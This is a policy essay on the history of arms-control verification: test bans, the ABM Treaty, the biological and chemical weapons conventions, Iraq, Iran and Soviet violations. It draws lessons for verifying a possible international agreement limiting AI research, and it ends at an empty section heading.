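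The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set them off, so even this restriction depends on something a neighbour can detect. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out other underground tests removed the need for inspections. This omission also allowed weapons development to continue. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

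### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban to underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had allowed. Article I forbids any nuclear explosion anywhere. The text does not define an explosion, but the nuclear powers that negotiated it said they understood the ban to mean "zero yield", which rules out even very small explosions. The United States had earlier wanted to keep the right to conduct explosions equivalent to about four pounds of TNT.

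Weapons laboratories can still simulate explosions on supercomputers, study fusion with lasers and use chemical explosives to compress plutonium, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. India objected during the negotiations that this would let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons, and refused to sign. The objection was fair, as the United States built some of the world's fastest computers partly so that its laboratories could maintain warheads without testing them.

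Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, inspectors would have more data than in 1963. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities that detect tremors and sound waves in air and water, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve an inspection, which may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. But inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by the United States, China and several other states.

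The nuclear test-ban treaty's zero-yield rule is a small exception to the practice of banning only what others can observe, because the monitoring network could easily miss an experiment with a yield equal to a few pounds of TNT. Governments could accept that gap because such a small experiment is unlikely to produce a new kind of weapon, but small AI experiments might matter much more.

Scientists did much of the preparation before politicians were ready. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing the methods that the treaty's monitoring system later used. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI monitoring, but in short cycles, because AI changes too quickly for a two-decade programme.

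### Field tests and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 separated research more explicitly from the stages that follow it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles, because each would have responded to the other's defence by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per area.

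In Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The article does not mention research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard model", a rough working assembly, left the laboratory for field testing. He said an important reason for this definition was the difficulty of checking laboratory work. The Soviet negotiators went along with the definition, but the two sides never wrote it down as an agreed interpretation.

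The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that each side would verify compliance with its own satellites and other national technical means, rather than with inspectors. Both sides promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately conceal things. They also set up a joint commission where one side could raise a suspicion and the other could explain itself.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could leave research free because a successful experiment did not by itself protect a country. A nationwide defence needed large radars that took years to build and were easy to see, so the negotiators paid close attention to radars. In most cases they banned new phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. They allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country,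 facing outwards, where they would be of little use for directing a defence of the interior. If one side decided to break the treaty and build a nationwide defence, the other would probably have several years to respond.

The two governments did limit the spread of knowledge in one respect, by agreeing not to give other countries blueprints or technical descriptions specially prepared for building the systems that the treaty covered. A comparable clause in an AI agreement might forbid the transfer of training methods or model weights, though violations would be much harder to detect.

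### The fight over reinterpretation

The boundary held for about a decade. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield that might use lasers and other weapons in space. American officials had said that the treaty did not allow the United States to develop and test such weapons, but on 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that it did.

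The argument was about a few words in Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional, narrow reading, the list describes the technology of 1972 and Article V also covers whatever replaces it, while on the broad reading Article V covers only the listed kinds of equipment. Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, required the two governments to discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles" before deploying them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded that this statement was the only restriction on new technology and that it did not prohibit testing.

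Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, argued that Agreed Statement D itself uses the term "ABM systems" for technology that did not yet exist, so the term cannot mean only the equipment of 1972. Harbour also noted that a comma precedes "currently consisting of" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system, and that in English a phrase set off this way adds information about a thing without narrowing what counts as one. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the wording ambiguous but still preferred the narrow reading, since a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly succeed if it covered only old technology. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, pointed out that the Soviet Union had been strong in existing missile defences and the United States in new ones, so the broad reading would mean that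 Moscow had permanently given up its own advantage while letting the United States keep its.

Two senators who read the secret negotiating record disagreed about what it showed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Senator Pete Wilson spent six hours reading it and concluded that the American negotiators had tried to get the narrow interpretation, failed, and then told the Senate that they had succeeded. Senator Sam Nunn studied the same material and rejected the administration's case, though he granted that the record contained "some ambiguities". Sofaer admitted that the review of the Senate's own proceedings had been "incomplete", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

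Smith said that the new interpretation would make the treaty "a dead letter". After protests from Congress and from allies, the administration called the broad reading "fully justified" but promised to keep to the narrow one. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on condition that no later president reinterpret it in a way that contradicted what officials had told senators. These domestic checks worked, but the government that had reinterpreted the earlier treaty was a democracy, and a dictatorship could have changed its interpretation in secret.

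Even under the narrow reading, lawyers could argue that a weapons test was allowed. The Pentagon planned to test a powerful laser, Zenith Star, in space, and argued that it was not a forbidden component, partly because it turned slowly and ran on batteries that lasted half an hour. Soviet satellites could not have confirmed either claim. Brent Scowcroft, soon to be President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, suggested that Americans ask whether they would object if the Soviets ran the same test. A similar rule would be useful for AI research, because a company could describe almost any experiment as safety work.

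The Soviet government tried to extend the ban to research. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists records that in 1985 it sought a comprehensive ban on "space-strike arms" that included research on them. At the Reykjavik summit the next year, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted all work on the shield kept inside the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. The Soviet Union, which was behind in the technology, wanted a stricter limit than the United States, which was ahead, would accept. The United States is ahead in AI, so Beijing could gain from a limit on research if it believed the limit would bind American laboratories.

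### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, has a broader ban and no inspectors. In Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article again does not mention research. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union left that ban out of the text they agreed on in 1971.

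The omission makes sense because vaccine research and weapons research can look the same to an inspector. The convention's test of "types and quantities" is more useful for judging a large stockpile of anthrax than a few test tubes.

A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators tried to add a protocol with declarations of relevant facilities, visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Daley writes that disputes over export controls also hindered the talks. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form.

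Members began new talks in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. The group was asked to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but did not. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. In 2026, more than half a century after it was signed, the convention still has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the lack of verification as a serious weakness and notes that defectors, not the convention's own procedures, exposed a secret Soviet programme.

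### Chemistry by the gram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, goes further in restricting laboratory work. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount that fits that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

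The drafters also set limits by weight for the most dangerous substances, such as nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them across all permitted purposes. It may make them in one small declared plant and in a few other approved facilities that each produce no more than 10 kilograms a year. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare that production.

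China, Russia and the United States all accepted these rules, which set limits, checked by inspectors, on materials that researchers use. Chemists can still think, publish and run simulations freely. An AI agreement could similarly limit the compute used for capabilities research and exempt small experiments.

An exemption for AI experiments would be harder to maintain, though, because researchers could achieve more within the same limit each year as algorithms improved. A hundred grams of nerve agent, by contrast, is about as dangerous today as it was in 1997. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the AI limit or agree on a formula for doing so.

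Members can also ask for a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the inspectors can set out on 12 hours' notice and the accused state has no right to refuse. It can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or restricting which rooms inspectors enter, but it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival at the border. The executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority.

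No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it got its information, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. The right to ask may still deter some cheating, since any government might use it. But after almost thirty years nobody knows how well it would work against a great power, so an AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would depend on an untested procedure. The 108 hours would also be a bigger problem for AI, because a laboratory can delete files much faster than it can decontaminate a chemical plant.

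### Germany and Iraq after defeat

Governments have directly limited research in other countries when they had enough power over them. In April 1946 the four powers occupying Germany issued Control Council Law No. 25, which dissolved military research organisations and forbade fundamental research that was wholly or mainly military. It also forbade applied research in a list of fields that included nuclear physics and rocket propulsion, and required permission for applied research in a second list. Laboratories needed authorisation, had to report on their work and were subject to inspection.

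The occupiers could enforce all this because they governed the country and controlled its police and borders, and the Germans had no say. They also took many of the best scientists home to work on their own weapons, which moved some research out of Germany without ending it. In West Germany most of these controls ended with the occupation in 1955.

Iraq's government survived its defeat in 1991 but had little choice about the ceasefire terms. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with their "research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". Iraq also had to promise not to develop nuclear weapons or keep facilities for researching them. A few months later, Resolution 707 required it to halt all nuclear activity until the Council was satisfied, except for the use of isotopes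 in medicine, farming and industry.

The Council backed these demands with sanctions and empowered the inspectors to go almost anywhere, take documents and destroy equipment. In 2002, Resolution 1441 added the right to interview Iraqis outside the country and to help their families leave. The Council evidently thought scientists who knew about secret work would not talk freely where the government could punish them or their relatives. AI inspectors would probably have the same difficulty in China, but the Security Council could not impose such terms there, because China can veto its resolutions.

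### Iran's centrifuges and Section T

Iran negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal under severe sanctions and accepted its limits largely to escape them. Some of those limits applied to research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. For the first ten years, Iran could test only a short list of advanced models with uranium, and only in small numbers. For most of that time, it could test only one machine of some models. The deal also required Iran to set up the tests so that it could not collect the enriched uranium they produced.

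Iranian engineers could still design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. Before building a prototype for mechanical testing, Iran had to submit the project to a commission of the countries in the deal for approval. This limit was close to the one Smith described in 1972, but it applied somewhat earlier in the process. Inspectors were also on site to count the machines.

In Section T, a short part of an annex, the negotiators went beyond what anyone could readily observe. It has no end date, and it forbids four activities that could contribute to a nuclear weapon:

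- Designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices.
- Work on systems that set off explosives at many points at once, of a kind suitable for a nuclear weapon.
- Work on specialised cameras and other instruments for studying such explosions.
- Work on neutron sources driven by explosives.

The text allows exceptions for the explosive systems and the instruments if they are for non-nuclear purposes, the commission approves them and the work is monitored. It allows no exception for the computer models and does not mention monitoring them.

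That omission led to a dispute in 2017. Yukiya Amano, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that Section T, unlike other parts of the deal, did not commit Iran to declare its activities or allow access. Russia maintained that the agency had no mandate to check compliance with the section. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that a promise nobody could verify was empty. Some former inspectors thought the agency could use its general right to request access to suspicious sites.

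Both sides were partly right. The IAEA could ask to visit a building where it suspected forbidden work, and a firing chamber or a high-speed camera is hard to explain away. But a weapon simulation needs only a computer and people who understand the physics, neither of which would stand out to inspectors. Even if the agency learned which building to visit, the deal's procedure for settling a dispute over access could take 24 days. Section T therefore did very little to help the agency discover forbidden work, but it was still useful as a legal rule. If a defector or a stolen document proved that Iran had done the work, Iran could not claim that it was permitted.

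### Owning the dangerous work

American officials had considered the limits of inspection long before any of these agreements. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published that March, concluded that an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons would give no security if it relied only on inspection and other "police-like methods".

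They reasoned that the work that leads to a reactor and the work that leads to a bomb are the same for much of the way, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with legal facilities. Inspectors would need to understand both the science and the people they were watching, but talented scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. As the science advanced, inspectors who did no research themselves would no longer know what to look for. Governments would meanwhile keep competing in the permitted work, and each would suspect the others of preparing for the agreement to collapse.

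The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that no government could easily get ahead of it. Nations and private bodies could do safer work under its licence, such as using isotopes in medicine.

If the authority alone could legally run enrichment plants, any other enrichment plant would be a violation. Inspection would be simpler because nobody would have to prove a government's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alarmed but not defenceless.

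The United States presented a modified version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. It added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of American bombs to come first, and saw international ownership as an intrusion on its sovereignty. The plan failed, and governments later built the kind of inspection system that the consultants had thought inadequate, centred on the IAEA.

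Goldstein and Salib partly revived the idea when they proposed a joint American and Chinese laboratory to avoid a race. An international body might own the largest AI clusters and conduct all frontier research on them. Its staff would know what the latest methods could do, which would help inspectors elsewhere recognise forbidden work. But a state could seize a cluster on its territory, and a researcher could carry away ideas much more easily than uranium. The founding governments would also have to hand over their most valuable companies, or at least much of those companies' work, and the United States now has far more to hand over than any other country.

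### Which cases resemble AI research

| Agreement | Object limited | Observable sign | Access granted | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Explosions outside the ground | Fallout, light and sound waves | None | None |
| Test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Tremors, sound waves, radioactive particles and gases | Sensor network; inspections once in force | None |
| ABM Treaty | Field tests and deployment of missile defences | Radars, launchers, test flights | None; satellites only | None |
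| Biological convention | Development, production and stocks | Few clear signs | None | None |
| Chemical convention | Weapons, and quantities used in research | Stocks, plants, chemical traces | Routine and challenge inspections | None |
| Law No. 25 | Military research | Laboratories and staff | Complete | Occupation |
| Resolution 687 | Weapons and research facilities | Sites, equipment, documents | Almost unlimited | Defeat and sanctions |
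| Iran: centrifuges | Type and number of test machines | Machines at declared sites | Regular inspections | Sanctions |
| Iran: weapon simulations | Computer models | Almost none | Disputed | Sanctions |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan | National ownership of dangerous work | Any plant outside the authority | International ownership | None; never adopted |

AI research belongs in several of these rows, depending on its scale. Large experiments at declared data centres are most like Iran's centrifuge tests and the nerve agents in the chemical convention. All three involve equipment or material that inspectors can count, and an agreement could limit how much researchers use. The comparison is weaker on one point, because inspectors can identify a centrifuge or a nerve agent on sight, but a chip doing forbidden research looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

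Small AI experiments, like the Iranian weapon simulations, run on ordinary computers and can be done almost anywhere. Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research, much as vaccine research overlaps with weapons research under the Biological Weapons Convention. The precedents give little reason to expect that inspectors could enforce a ban on such work, though a government might still want one in the treaty so that a whistleblower's evidence would have legal force.

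The ABM Treaty let two great powers that distrusted each other leave research unrestricted and still feel fairly safe, because turning a successful experiment into a working defence took years of visible construction. An AI developer that already has a large cluster may need only a few months to turn a new training method into a much more capable model, and can then copy the model very easily. An AI treaty with its limit at the equivalent of field testing would therefore give much less warning, unless it also limited the size of clusters.

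Almost all the laboratory access in the table came from defeat, occupation or sanctions, which Washington could not impose on China as others did on Germany, Iraq or Iran. The chemical convention is the exception, but its members were giving up weapons that most of their armies no longer valued much. The United States and China value frontier AI far more. An American negotiator could cite the convention as proof that great powers will accept limits on what researchers use, along with inspections, but would have to offer inspections of American laboratories on the same terms.

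## Violations, secret programmes and kept agreements

In late 1971 the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, and in April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention that banned such weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the country was already violating the convention's most important provisions when it signed. Anyone who proposes an AI agreement with an authoritarian state has to account for this kind of cheating. But the same government later destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched, and some well-known accusations of cheating have turned out to be wrong.

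### Biopreparat

More than half of the Soviet biological weapons programme's staff worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. Kenneth Alibek, its former first deputy director, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that seven or eight reserve plants could together have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

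Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) explain how an organisation of that size kept its secret. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Many employees were told that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance were told that it was developing weapons for attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance. A senior Biopreparat scientist later said that only a child could have failed to guess the real purpose.

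Even those who guessed might not have known that the work was illegal. Pravda reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print the articles setting out what it banned. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, learned that his work broke a treaty only after he defected, according to The Spectator (1993). An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have the same weakness unless scientists in every country could read its terms.

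The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and foreign reporters had watched the Army dispose of its weapons. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion to cancer research had barely started, and he complained that the visit was superficial. For a time after 1969, the FBI and the Army also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme continued. The programme's historians call this deception "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, although it does not appear in the available documents of the Soviet leadership. If a country slowed its AI research alone, without inspections that its rival trusted, the rival might not believe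 it either.

The first strong sign of the programme was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. A military biological facility stood just upwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept to that story despite repeated American protests. *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989) records that a delegation from the Academy met Soviet colleagues in Moscow on 6 October 1989 to discuss the control of biological weapons. They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which, according to Zilinskas, took part in the secret programme. Later that month, more than 17 years after Moscow signed the convention, Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the whole system.

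The cover-up continued after Pasechnik's defection. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents from that winter, when the Foreign Ministry proposed giving the Americans some information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said, and the ministry backed down the next day. In May 1990, after the American and British ambassadors had protested, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading summary of the programme. Leitenberg says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew of the programme and denied it to Western leaders. Even so, in a system this secretive, a leader who wanted to keep an agreement might not have known whether his officials were keeping it.

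Western officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. They kept it private to avoid weakening Gorbachev further. Their first visits to the laboratories, in January 1991, left them more suspicious. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, promised to close it and agreed to let American and British inspectors into military sites.

According to the University of Maryland's slides, the Russian military then used reciprocity to stop the inspections. The 1992 agreement gave each side the right to visit the other. Russian negotiators insisted on settling a long list of definitions and procedures before anyone could enter a military site, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks had collapsed by 1996. Three military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and Russia now denies that there was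 ever an offensive programme. An AI agreement would need equal access to be fair, so its negotiators should settle the procedures for visits before it takes effect.

Inspections had some influence on the Soviet biological weapons programme before they began. By November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its germ stockpiles because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreigners onto Soviet sites. Stocks and filling lines would have been hard to explain to visitors. The Politburo did not stop the advanced research, which could pass for vaccine work.

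### Iraq before 1995

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material that Iraq had declared. The inspectors did not discover that Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

After its defeat in 1991, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles, hid others, and denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the documents.

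Inspectors took longer to find the biological programme. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraqi officials could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 they admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting either into weapons.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, who could not know what he would say, admitted that they had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germ agents. They also led inspectors to a farm with more than half a million pages of documents, which they said Kamel had hidden there. His defection revealed how far the biological programme had gone. Inspectors had already traced Iraq's imports and forced it to admit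 that the programme existed, though people often credit Kamel with exposing it.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, on his orders. In 2002 and 2003, American officials cited his defection as proof of how well Iraq could hide things, but did not mention this statement.

Iraq kept its biological weapons secret for four years while under sanctions and inspections more intrusive than any great power would accept, but by then it had lost the use of most of its programmes. Inspections can slow even a programme that inspectors fail to find, because scientists hiding equipment and inventing cover stories have less time for research.

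### A radar in Siberia

Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to give early warning of missile attack, although the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country. It was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and its antenna pointed north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

American satellites found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in the summer of 1983. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Its location and direction were poorly suited to that purpose, but satellite photographs could not prove its intended use. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished building. Two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated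 the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to demolish it. The planners had apparently chosen the site because a legal radar further north would have been harder and more expensive to build.

The Soviet Union took six years to admit that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the radar never went into service. Satellites had found it when it was still years from completion, so the United States had time to argue. The Soviet Union complained in turn that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same treaty. The United States maintained that it was only modernising old ones.

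### A missile and two launchers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and Russia inherited the obligation. American officials say Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s.

A missile like the 9M729 fits on a truck, and from above its launcher looks much like a legal one. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, and only someone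 who knew that both involved the same missile could see the violation.

The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. For years Russia denied that any such missile existed. After American officials identified the missile as the 9M729 in 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said its range was 480 kilometres. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018, but the United States never published the underlying intelligence, so outsiders had to rely largely on trust.

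The treaty's inspections could not help, because they had ended in 2001. The United States spent six years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, then left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own land-based cruise missile 16 days later. An AI developer could use the Russian method by splitting a forbidden experiment into parts that each look permitted. Inspectors would miss the violation if they checked every run separately.

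### Missiles destroyed under inspection

Dodge and Hochberg rely on German and Soviet violations to argue that an AI treaty would fail. A supporter of treaties could use the early years of the INF Treaty and of the Iran deal to argue the opposite. Neither set of examples shows how often such governments cheat, because each side picks examples that fit its argument.

The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union and the United States three years to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. Crews burned or exploded the rocket motors, crushed the casings and cut up the launchers while inspectors from the other side watched.

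To check that production had stopped, each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for 13 years. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked almost identical from outside to that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors therefore measured the large vehicles that left the plant, X-rayed some of their cargo and could open a missile canister up to eight times a year. They did not need to enter the workshops, so other secrets stayed protected. This was a fairly inexpensive way to tell similar products apart, but it worked because a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail.

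In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union was destroying at home. Moscow had transferred them before signing the treaty and had not told the Americans, who accused it of bad faith. These were a few dozen missiles out of thousands, and the main reductions went ahead.

The Soviet leadership destroyed these missiles while it was hiding Biopreparat. The same regime kept one agreement and broke the other, so regime type can't explain the difference. Much of it may be due to inspections, which only the missile treaty had. But missiles are also easier to count than germs, and Moscow had a strong interest in getting rid of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

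### Iran from 2016 to 2018

Iran had deceived inspectors before it agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the IAEA then found Iran had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under the deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out almost all its enriched uranium and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. From January 2016 the IAEA checked the main limits continuously and reported on them every three months. Iran stayed within its limits of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, and 5,060 older centrifuges running at its main plant. Its stock of heavy water, which some reactors need, exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes twice in 2016, by 0.9 and 0.1 tonnes, and both times Iran sent some abroad.

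President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. The administration argued that the deal was too weak on Iran's nuclear programme and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. The day after the announcement, the IAEA's head said Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then exceeded the limit on its uranium stock in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

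The IAEA's reports are strong evidence about centrifuges and uranium at declared sites, but much weaker evidence about activity elsewhere. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse. It described weapons research, mostly from before 2004, in more detail than Iran had admitted. IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. These discoveries showed that Iran had kept its records of how to build a bomb and had not told inspectors the whole truth, but they did not prove that it had broken the 2015 limits.

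### Leaving in the open

The United States openly announced that it was leaving the Iran deal, rather than violating it in secret. Other countries can see an open withdrawal and respond to it, whereas a secret violation works only while they continue to comply. But a government deciding whether to sign an agreement cares about both, because either could leave it worse off than if it had never signed.

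President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so six months later, as the treaty allowed. Bush wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia replied by abandoning START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. When Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. Six months' notice was reasonable for missile defences, which take years to build, but an AI developer could make much more progress in that time.

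Russia has also suspended or left agreements openly. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections under the treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

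China was not a party to the ABM Treaty or New START, but it was a party to the Iran deal and continued to support it after the United States left. A Chinese official who expected Washington to abandon an AI agreement after the next election could cite recent examples. The Iran deal is the most damaging of these, because Iran kept to the central limits in return for sanctions relief and lost most of that relief anyway. This makes it harder for Washington to persuade other governments that they will benefit from complying, and gives China a reason to want the benefits of an AI agreement early.

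### False alarms

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found toxins in a few samples. Other laboratories could not confirm the result. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted mostly of pollen, and traced them to swarms of wild honeybees that defecate in flight. The United States never withdrew the accusation. The University of Maryland's slides list no production of such toxins in the Soviet programme.

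Sceptics of the yellow rain story also went too far. *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in September 1988, called the story "largely discredited" and also dismissed the American account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A year later Pasechnik defected. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility. The American government had been wrong about yellow rain but right about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, and in the 1980s outsiders had trouble telling which accusation to believe.

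The accusations against Iraq before the invasion of March 2003 did far more harm. Washington and London said Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found no stockpiles, but they did find some missiles that exceeded the permitted range and were still destroying them when the war began. The IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. After the invasion, an American-led survey concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in 1991.

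Some of the worst evidence came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons and later admitted inventing them. Iraq's behaviour had made such stories easier to believe. It had lied until 1995, destroyed many weapons without witnesses or adequate records, and then obstructed inspectors for fear of an attack. By 2003 it could not prove that the missing weapons were gone, and governments that expected cheating treated the lack of proof as evidence that it still had them.

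### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

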